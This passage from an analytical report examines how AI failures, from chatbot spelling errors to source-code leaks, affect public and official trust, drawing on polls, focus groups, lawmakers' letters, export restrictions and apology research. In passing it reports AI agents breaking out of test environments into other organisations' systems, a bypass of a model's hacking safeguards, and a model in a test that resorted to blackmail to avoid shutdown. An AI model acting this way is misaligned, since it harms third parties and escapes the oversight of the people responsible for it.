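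Reuters/Ipsos and Navigator asked different questions, so both trends could be real, but neither is much evidence of how failures affect trust. Readers might conclude that the summer's incidents were turning people against AI if they saw only the Reuters/Ipsos figures, or that the incidents hadn't bothered people if they saw only Navigator's.

### How many people noticed

A failure can affect trust only among people who hear about it, and pollsters rarely ask whether respondents have. The most useful figures on AI errors come from *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults conducted in October 2025, two months after the blueberry error.

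In that survey, 53.3% agreed that they had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real, and 46.6% had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. Some 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive. People tend to agree with statements like these, so the figures may be a little high.

Most people therefore seem to know already that chatbots make mistakes, many from experience. Another wrong answer is unsurprising and should barely change what they believe. This may explain why trust in information from AI hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. It doesn't explain how people would react to a mistake that seemed much stupider than the ones they were used to. Eom and colleagues also did not ask whether seeing wrong answers had changed anyone's trust in developers.

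Company mistakes probably reach far fewer people. Navigator Research found that 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about a recent White House summit with technology executives and an executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence". If most people heard so little about that, few are likely to have followed a packaging error in a programming tool. No poll appears to have asked how many Americans heard about either of Anthropic's March leaks.

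### Focus groups and the Hugging Face break-in

Most participants in a series of focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face break-in either, and many were horrified when they learned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups, in late July and mid-August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, so researchers can see which passages work.

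The July script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, to argue that people should worry about catastrophic AI risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that participants stopped seeing future catastrophes as implausible scaremongering.

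Dislike of the executives doesn't fully explain why the first script failed. Republicans viewed Musk favourably by a 31-point margin in the Navigator Research poll, yet a warning from Musk and two other executives did not convince the conservatives in the July groups. They may have thought the executives were guessing about the future or advertising their products' power, and an actual break-in is harder to dismiss for either reason.

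People can also believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it to deal with the danger. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to questions about AI. Musk's warnings about the dangers of AI made an impression on many of them, but most did not trust him to manage the risk. An executive who warns of catastrophe may therefore convince people that AI is more dangerous without increasing their trust in the safeguards.

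The Engagious results are suggestive at best. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor any measure of the effect. The script also changed in other ways between the rounds. Engagious replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with the argument that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. It also added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like something from Hollywood. Either change could have made participants more receptive to the rest of the message. A proper test would have randomly assigned people to hear either the executives' warnings or the break-in story, with everything else identical.

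Engagious was also looking for "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so it had reason to choose the most effective version of the story. It did test an opposing, optimistic script, which it says contained many weak arguments. Participants in the August groups may have responded to how the story was told as much as to the facts.

Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about trivial failures. The break-in was a serious security failure by a capable AI, so it gave participants reason to think AI more dangerous and to doubt OpenAI's control of it. An AI miscounting the letters in a word gives them no reason to think AI more dangerous, and may make it seem less so. Greater worry also may not have changed what people wanted the government to do. In July, participants had supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

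### Why polls can't isolate a trivial failure

Even a failure that destroyed the trust of everyone who heard about it could fail to show up in a national poll. Suppose one adult in ten hears about a leak, and these people are as trusting as everyone else. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 24% of adults had some or a lot of trust in AI leaders, so 2.4% of adults would hear about the leak and have such trust to lose. If they all lost it, the national figure would drop to 21.6%. Two separate polls would need about 4,800 respondents each to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, more than three times as many as took part in the March poll.

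A more realistic leak might change the minds of one in five of these people. The national figure would then fall by about half a point, and each poll would need more than 120,000 respondents to detect that fall. Interviewing the same people twice reduced the uncertainty in the Annenberg Public Policy Center result from about 4.8 points in either direction to about 3.7, which is still far too much to detect a half-point fall.

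Some people who already distrust AI companies can become more distrustful, for example by moving from "not so much" trust to none. Combining the two answers into one headline number hides this shift. Pollsters could report the change in the lowest category separately. That category had 45% of adults in September, so it could still grow.

Other news also makes it hard to link changes in trust to particular failures. Between March and September 2026, Americans heard about leaks, break-ins, job losses, data centres, a dispute between Anthropic and the government, and scientific discoveries made with AI. Polls taken before and after this period measure the combined effect, so they can't isolate the effect of one leak, let alone separate the effects of two leaks less than a week apart.

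The answers would be hard to interpret even if nothing else had happened, because people who make the capability inference can offset those who make the control inference. Annenberg interviewed some people twice, and their answers about AI's effect on the country correlated at only 0.64 between the two interviews. Some of the difference comes from careless answers, but some may come from real changes of mind that cancelled each other out.

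Polls already under way when a failure occurs offer a better test. Researchers can compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after, which leaves much less time for other events to affect the results. Slingshot Strategies ran its poll from 23 March to 3 April 2026, which covered both of Anthropic's leaks, and asked people which AI companies they trusted and why. Researchers could check its recordings for unprompted mentions of the leaks. With 1,087 respondents, the comparison would detect only a large effect, and people who answer a survey early may differ from those who answer late. Spoken reasons still have an advantage over a percentage, because someone who brings up a leak can also say whether it made them doubt the company's safeguards or only amused them.

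## How have lawmakers and officials reacted?

Lawmakers and officials usually have to give reasons, so their letters and orders can show which inference they are making, something poll percentages rarely do. In the United States, they have clearly made the control inference after serious incidents. After trivial ones, the best-documented response is a single letter in which that inference is only faintly present. The capability inference had White House support in August 2025, but less than a year later the same administration was restricting AI models on national security grounds.

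### A letter about the leaks

A post that claimed to link to Anthropic's leaked source code drew more than 30 million views, according to The Spokesman-Review. On 2 April 2026, within days of the leak, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat active on AI and cybersecurity, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* reports that he asked about the leaks and the company's decision to roll back some internal safety protocols. Anthropic had made that decision in late February, before the March leaks, when it dropped a commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures, according to AI Productivity's *Congressman Presses Anthropic on Claude Code Source Leak and Safety Rollbacks*.

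Gottheimer connected the leak and the safety protocols through national security, particularly concerns about China. He worried that the leak could help others copy Claude, writing, "If it is replicated, we sacrifice the competitive edge." He was also concerned about the safety protocols because hackers backed by the Chinese Communist Party had exploited Claude the year before, and he feared that Anthropic's forthcoming model, Mythos, would help with more cyberattacks.

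In the passages that Axios published, Gottheimer stopped short of the full control inference, which is that a company unable to keep its own code private can't be trusted to run its safeguards. He raised the two worries together but didn't argue that one supported the other. He came closest to that argument when he asked how susceptible Claude was to further attacks by outsiders. The leak was weak evidence for the danger he described, because the model itself had not leaked.

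Gottheimer opened his letter by taking Anthropic's side against the Pentagon, which had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. He wanted the government to keep using Claude, so he had a reason to care how well Anthropic guarded it.

The leak probably had more effect on when Gottheimer wrote than on what he believed. His office issued the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026) on 20 March, before either of that month's leaks, and in it he called the administration's plans for AI a "half-measure". Another House Democrat, Valerie Foushee, had criticised Anthropic's retreat from its safety commitments even earlier, calling the reports "deeply troubling" on 26 February in *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic* (2026).

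In May Gottheimer praised Anthropic over a separate matter. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic had given about forty organisations access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in important software. Non-disclosure agreements kept them from warning others about what they found. Gottheimer asked Anthropic to lift that restriction, and it added exceptions to the agreements. He said the company had "done the right thing here", according to *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

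Neither Gottheimer's statement nor the letter his office published with it mentions the leaks, though the headline alone could suggest he had forgiven them. Anthropic could satisfy him on the agreements by changing their terms, but it can't settle a complaint about leaks that way, because it will take time to see whether its new precautions work. His praise also didn't extend to voluntary safeguards in general. Two weeks later, in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he complained that the order's voluntary measures lacked "real teeth".

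### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took much stronger action than sending a letter. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners because of its ability to find security holes. It then publicly released Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. The assurance that Fable was safe to release therefore depended heavily on those safeguards.

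On 12 June, within days of the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, as five senators recounted in a letter (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it was using its powers over technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency, but gave the public no explanation. Anthropic said officials had acted after learning of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon had alerted the government to its researchers' findings. None of the reported reasons involved the March leaks.

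Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could provide similar abilities. More than 50 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse its decision. Reuters' *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (2026) reports that one of them, Alex Stamos, called the decision "an overreaction" and said that Anthropic and the third party that reported the problem disagreed about how serious it was.

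Anthropic's objection is a good response to the government's decision to single it out. If researchers can find a narrow bypass in almost any model, finding one in Fable hardly shows that Anthropic's safeguards are worse than other developers'. But the objection is not very reassuring about the industry, since it implies that every developer's safeguards have gaps. The seriousness of each gap then depends on how much harm it allows, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge that.

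Officials seem to have believed Anthropic's warnings about the model and doubted its safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Suppose a bypass lowers an official's confidence in the safeguards from 0.9 to 0.8. Under the earlier formula for perceived danger, c × (1 − s), perceived danger rises by only 0.01 if the official thinks the model has a 0.1 probability of being able to cause a catastrophe, but by 0.09 if that probability is 0.9. A developer that convinces officials its AI is dangerous should therefore expect them to react more strongly to any gap in the safeguards.

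Politics may also explain the restriction. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Some evidence suggests that officials' concern was real. Duncan reports that they had already considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic withdrew it. On 26 June OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration.

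That same day, Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew them after his department evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion means the technology reaching people who should not have it. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactively looking for security problems and dealing with them.

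It isn't clear whether officials had come to trust the safeguards. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That could mean technical changes, new promises or both. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that nobody outside knows how much competitive pressure affected the decision.

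Members of Congress from both parties criticised the process. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind its decision, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. In August the five senators, all Democrats, asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated bypass or a fixable weakness from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. Without an answer, developers can't tell which failures will lead officials to reject their assurances. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly argues that one-off private orders leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat.

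### Letters after the break-ins

On 10 August 2026, after Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 21 other House Democrats wrote to Amodei. Their letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) contained 17 numbered questions, several of which asked whether anyone should believe the company's account. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that another letter, to OpenAI about its own models' break-in, had 29 signatures.

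The lawmakers asked Anthropic on what basis it could assure people that no comparable incident remained undiscovered. They also challenged its original claim that the incidents were operational failures and not alignment failures. They pointed out that the evidence seemed to consist of the models' own written reasoning, and that Anthropic had found in its research that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had tested the claim in other ways, such as by rerunning the tests under different conditions.

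Both doubts were well founded. Anthropic found a fourth case that month and withdrew the claim in September, though the letter may not have prompted either step. The letter was more careful than Gottheimer's in what it inferred about control. The failure was in the barriers around the models, so the lawmakers could ask who had checked the test environment, who had been monitoring it and what Anthropic still did not know.

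Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar called the reply "insufficient". In a second letter, Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions. One question was about how often, over the past year, models used inside the company had acted outside their authorised environment. Anthropic had also told him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the three incidents. Casar called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" without the logs.

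The lawmaker objected that a company would probably give the same assurance whether or not it was true, so the assurance alone was weak evidence. He did not say it was false. Logs would be better evidence because they could show that the company was wrong. This is the clearest case of a lawmaker refusing to accept a safety assurance, and it followed months of undetected break-ins rather than an embarrassing mistake.

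OpenAI released a full technical report on 26 August, and Rep. Greg Casar asked Anthropic to publish one of comparable depth. Yet on the day he wrote to Anthropic, he also told OpenAI that its response was insufficient and that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of its investigation, according to his office. Neither company had released the logs he had requested, so fuller disclosure might still satisfy him.

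The 22 House members who signed the letter to Anthropic made up about 5% of the chamber, and all belonged to the party out of power. Some of their requests went well beyond the incidents. They asked whether Anthropic would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, which on the same day released a letter urging Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with AI companies' chief executives. Concern about such incidents extended beyond Democrats. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. The bill would require reports of critical safety incidents and create a new undersecretary of commerce for AI security, according to CFO Dive.

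### Safety assurances as consumer claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

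The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including misleading customers. It could request a company's marketing materials and safeguard records together to compare what the company told customers with what it did. Safety assurances that once seemed like statements of good intentions could then become evidence in a lawsuit, and companies that had promised less would have fewer claims to defend.

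Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July. This suggests that the summer's break-ins did not cause the investigation, though they may have widened it or made it more urgent. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says only that the investigation started that summer and that the agency declined to comment further.

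Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that AI companies were trying to panic Americans into demanding regulations that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. He suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger even as his agency investigated their safeguards. These positions are compatible because a company can profit from both frightening regulators and reassuring customers.

Officials still gave voluntary promises some role. On 29 September, AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police themselves, although Walker notes that its rules resembled what they were already doing. Less than two weeks later, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, told the industry to report incidents immediately and fix them. That instruction followed what the administration called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems.

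### After GPT-5 disappointed

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many people found it underwhelming even before they tested whether it could spell "blueberry". Two days later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. "Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence was now "effectively proven wrong".

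Sacks's argument resembles the capability inference but does not use silly mistakes as evidence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his reasons. He wrote that the doomers had expected one leading model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but that the best models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. He also acknowledged that AI was making strong progress and that the situation could change.

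His evidence counts against the view that one company was already pulling away from the rest. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen later, because competing models could also have similar scores in the years before one of them began to improve itself. Competition doesn't make the models harmless either, because if five companies have equally capable models and any one of them could help someone build a weapon, all five sets of safeguards have to work.

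The launch was also a poor measure of AI progress. The Transformer article *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger improvement, and that AI was still advancing quickly. OpenAI already had an unreleased model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The article predicted that policymakers would come to believe progress was slowing and see less urgency in preparing for more powerful AI.

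GPT-5 may have given Sacks a new argument for an opinion he already held. In November 2025, he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires, according to Fortune (2025). Kahn reports that he has also accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain favourable regulation. Someone who thinks the warnings are a lobbying strategy has good reason to repeat that opinion when a model disappoints, but little reason to revise it when one does well. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described Sacks's post as widely discussed, but that does not show how many officials agreed with it.

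By late 2026 the administration was no longer acting as if the danger were overhyped. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that members of both parties voiced fears about AI at a congressional roundtable in April, where discussion turned to the technology's existential risks. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before their release. Ten days later, when Sacks had already left his post, the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos.

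This change came despite embarrassing mistakes. In February 2026, chatbots were telling people to walk to the car wash, and four months later officials were treating an AI's hacking skills as a national security problem. But Ferguson's remark about a "moat" shows that suspicion of the people giving the warnings outlasted the belief that AI had stalled.

### When officials saw bias

Officials reacted differently to one well-known product error, which they treated as a sign of ideological bias. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" that used a similar example, of a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order told federal agencies to buy only language models that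 were truthful and ideologically neutral.

This complaint was about bias, not catastrophe. Google had explained that it tuned Gemini to show a range of people and failed to account for cases where that made no sense. If so, the pictures were a competence violation, and a critic could have used them to make the control inference, since Google did not get the behaviour it wanted. The order instead blamed the developer's priorities, which is closer to alleging an integrity violation. Sacks's priorities were similar to the order's, according to Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential*.

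How officials interpret an error affects what they ask a company to fix. The company could satisfy an order by making its model draw Vikings accurately, even if the model's filter on weapons advice were still broken.

### Did the failures change anyone's position?

Politicians can use an AI failure to promote something they already wanted. One way to check for this is to compare what they wanted before and after the failure.

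| Who | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Gottheimer | Called federal AI plans a half-measure (March 2026) | Called voluntary federal measures toothless (June 2026) |
| Foushee | Criticised Anthropic's weaker safety commitments (February 2026) | Signed the letter about the break-ins (August 2026) |
| Obernolte | Proposed a package of AI regulations (June 2026) | Introduced the FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
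| Commerce Department | Said it would scrap a rule limiting AI exports (May 2025) | Restricted two AI models (June 2026) |

Only Commerce clearly changed direction. The three lawmakers were already asking for more regulation, so their later actions are weak evidence that a failure changed their minds, though the failure may have made them more confident or made the issue a higher priority. Commerce's reversal is more informative because it went against the administration's stated preference for leaving the industry alone. But it followed a powerful new model, a reported gap in that model's safeguards, and months of conflict with Anthropic, so even this case provides no evidence about the effect of a trivial failure.

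Both lawmakers also had reason to choose examples the public would understand, because Gottheimer shared his letter with Axios and Casar's office published his. A leak is easier to explain than a revised safety policy, even when the lawmaker cares more about the policy.

The biggest gap in the record is the views of lawmakers who aren't worried, since they rarely write letters. Some of the other 434 House members may have read about the leaked code and concluded, as Anthropic did, that it was caused by human error in packaging the software.

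## What should a developer say about an embarrassing failure?

Anthropic blamed its source code leak on human error in packaging. A company in that position has to decide whether to mention danger, whether to speak first, whether to apologise, how much doubt to admit and how to explain the error. Researchers have tested most of these choices, though usually in studies of politicians, job applicants and vaccines rather than AI developers.

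### Whether to talk about danger

Airlines have long kept the word "safety" out of their advertising. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that airlines in the 1930s already had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work, any of which might make people think of a crash. Pan Am promoted its security in the 1980s, during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. According to Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, that disaster convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

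Gioino thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is repeating Pan Am's mistake, because a company that presents itself as the safe choice in AI implies that AI is unsafe. One Anthropic television advertisement opened on a burning house and then showed rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had thought it was satire.

Amodei had already answered this kind of criticism in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced nine days before Gioino's article. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but called this "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. He argued that people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of always looking for new ways to take advantage of them. He doubted that cheerful marketing would help and said AI companies would have to deliver the benefits they had promised,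 such as cures for cancer.

Neither Gioino nor Amodei has data on how warnings affect trust. Gioino's history describes what airlines did, but flying also became much safer over those decades, so the airlines' silence may have had little to do with people's confidence. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that his own warnings did no harm. The polls fit Amodei's account slightly better. The share of Americans who told Verasight that companies do more harm than good was much higher for social media companies than for AI companies, even though social media executives had not been warning that their products might cause a catastrophe. Warnings about AI could still have added to existing distrust.

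Airlines could also leave danger out of their advertisements because passengers could learn about it from regulators and accident investigators, who publish what they find. Much of the evidence about AI safeguards comes from developers, so officials would lose information they need if developers stopped discussing danger. A developer can leave danger out of its television advertising, as airlines did, and still discuss it fully in its risk reports.

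### Disclosing a failure first

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals their own wrongdoing before anyone else does. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, told 201 Canadian students about Brian, a politician who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. When an oversight committee revealed this, students rated Brian's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9. When Brian revealed it himself, they gave him 4.75. The rating rose to 5.63 if he also explained why he had come forward, and to 5.73 if he explained how his team had found the problem. Brian returned the money in every version.

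The effects were smaller when the researchers combined this experiment with five others (1,573 participants in total), some of which concerned a doctor whose patient had suffered complications. Disclosing first still made the person seem more trustworthy and a little more expert. Explaining the disclosure made the person seem more trustworthy still, but not more expert. That limits what a developer can gain, because whether a filter on weapons advice works depends on the developer's skill as well as its honesty.

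Companies can't count on even this benefit. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that revealing bad news before someone else did helped companies without a good reputation, but made no difference to consumers when the company had a good one. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that disclosing first worked when people were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them, so it may work less well on a public that expects every company to manage its image.

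A company also has to notice a failure before it can disclose it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face described the attack publicly. The two companies began communicating officially only four days later. Hugging Face's CEO, Clement Delangue, then asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so that others could study them.

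Anthropic had more control over the timing of *Project Vend* (2025), its account of how a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

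Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius, and admitted that it did not understand what had set off the blazer episode. It said the failures might matter because, if AI agents ran much more of the economy, several agents built on similar models could go wrong at the same time for similar reasons. It also argued against the capability inference, saying that better tools and smarter models could fix many of the mistakes. When it announced a second phase in December, Anthropic again began with the losses and the blazer.

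Anthropic's report on the shop is a good example of how to describe a trivial failure, but this failure was easy to disclose. Anthropic had set up the shop to find out what would go wrong, the customers were its own employees, and the report made its research look interesting. Publishing a gap in a weapons filter does a company much more harm. Nobody measured whether readers trusted Anthropic more after reading the report.

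Openness can also bring bad publicity. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page report on Claude Opus 4, describing a fictional test in which the model often resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reports that headlines focused on the blackmail and that critics said the results would make people distrust both the model and Anthropic. Goldman worried that other companies would respond by publishing less. That spring, OpenAI had already released one model without a safety report, and Google had released another weeks before publishing its report. A reader who compared the three companies only by the alarming headlines about them would have penalised the one that disclosed the most.

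### Apologising and denying

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reports the best-known experiments on apology. In it, 200 business students watched a recorded job interview with an accountant whose former employer had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. In half of the recordings she had supposedly not known the tax rules (a competence violation), and in the other half she had supposedly done it on purpose (an integrity violation). She either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

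Apology generally worked better when the accusation was about competence, and denial worked better when it was about integrity. Kim and colleagues argue that people know skilled people sometimes make mistakes, so admitting one does little harm and suggests that the person will improve. They also argue that people tend to think only a dishonest person would ever cheat, so admitting to it even once does lasting damage.

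In a second experiment, 444 students also read a state board's ruling that either found the accountant guilty or cleared her. The same pattern held under both rulings. She was also better off having apologized than having denied the accusation if the board found her guilty, and the reverse was true if it cleared her.

When the board found that the accountant had cheated on purpose, she fared almost as well on most measures if she had lied about it as if she had apologised. An AI company might see this as some support for apologising for mistakes and denying anything worse, whether or not the denial is true. Kim and colleagues regard the result as a fault in how people judge, and they suggest that managers give people stronger reasons to be honest.

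A false denial is much more dangerous for a developer than for that accountant. The students judged a stranger once, whereas officials deal with the same AI companies for years and often have to take their word for what happened. If one denial turns out to be a lie, officials have reason to doubt every other claim that only the company could check, including its claims about safeguards. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission might also take action against the company for deceiving customers. Cruise seriously damaged itself just by leaving out part of what had happened.

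The accountant's tax return was equally wrong in every version, and only the alleged reason for the error changed. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe any failure as a mistake. "Human error" may be accurate, as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, but a company that had ignored warnings for months would want to use the same words. It helps to ask when the company first knew about the problem and what it did then.

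Matching the reply to the type of accusation improved the students' view of the accountant's integrity and their willingness to hire her, but it did not significantly change their view of her competence in either experiment. If the board found her guilty, they thought her more competent when she had apologised than when she had denied the accusation, and if it cleared her, they thought her more competent when she had denied it. A developer's reputation for competence may therefore depend more on whether its reply turns out to be true than on whether the reply suits the type of failure.

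*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found in two experiments that declining to comment was a poor response to both kinds of accusation, since it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with robots that responded to their own failures, and concludes that an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective responses. But when a robot promised to do better and then failed again, people lost more trust than if it had said nothing. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) notes that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. In *Who's Sorry Now*, which studied chatbots, people generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but they disagreed about which kind of apology suited a hallucination.

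Google's record shows how a promise made after one failure can embarrass a company after the next. In 2023, a promotional video showed its chatbot Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Google responded that it would combine outside feedback with its own testing to ensure the quality, safety and "groundedness" (roughly, reliance on good sources) of Bard's answers. A year later, Google's AI Overviews took its advice about glue from a joke on a forum. Google had not strictly broken its promise, because AI Overviews was a different product, but few people who laughed at the screenshot would have cared about that difference.

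An apology or admission also needs to come with a remedy if someone has lost money. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline admitted that the answer was misleading and said it would update the chatbot, but refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia then ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

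### Admitting doubt

Governments faced a similar choice over COVID-19 vaccines, which worked well but had drawbacks. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Open statements about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more popular. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen points out that when people hesitate because of a real drawback, the authorities can still discuss it with them.

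If an AI developer's open account of a safeguard's weaknesses makes people less willing to accept its assurances, that may be the right result, because the risk may be higher than they had thought. Health authorities wanted people to take a vaccine that was good for most of them, but nobody outside an AI company has a comparable interest in getting the public to accept its assurances.

Admitting doubt is most useful when bad news comes later. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment in which 328 people in Britain imagined a government announcement about a new vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure and that there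 might be things the government did not yet know. The two groups trusted the government representative equally. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer to 40%.

Trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had read the confident version. The cautious announcement was wrong too, since 40% is below its whole range. It seems to have helped because people had been warned that the figure might change. A developer that has called a filter highly reliable should therefore expect to lose more trust over a gap than one that has published the filter's failure rate and said how uncertain that rate is.

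A developer can admit too much doubt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website from saying that vaccines do not cause autism to saying that nobody could rule out a link, although the research is fairly clear that they don't. University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read one version, the other, or neither. Those who read the doubtful version thought vaccines riskier and generally trusted the agency less. The researchers objected to expressing more doubt than the evidence supports, not to being open about uncertainty. By the same standard, a developer with good evidence that a leak did not expose its model weights should say so plainly, instead of suggesting that it might have to sound humble.

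### Explaining the error

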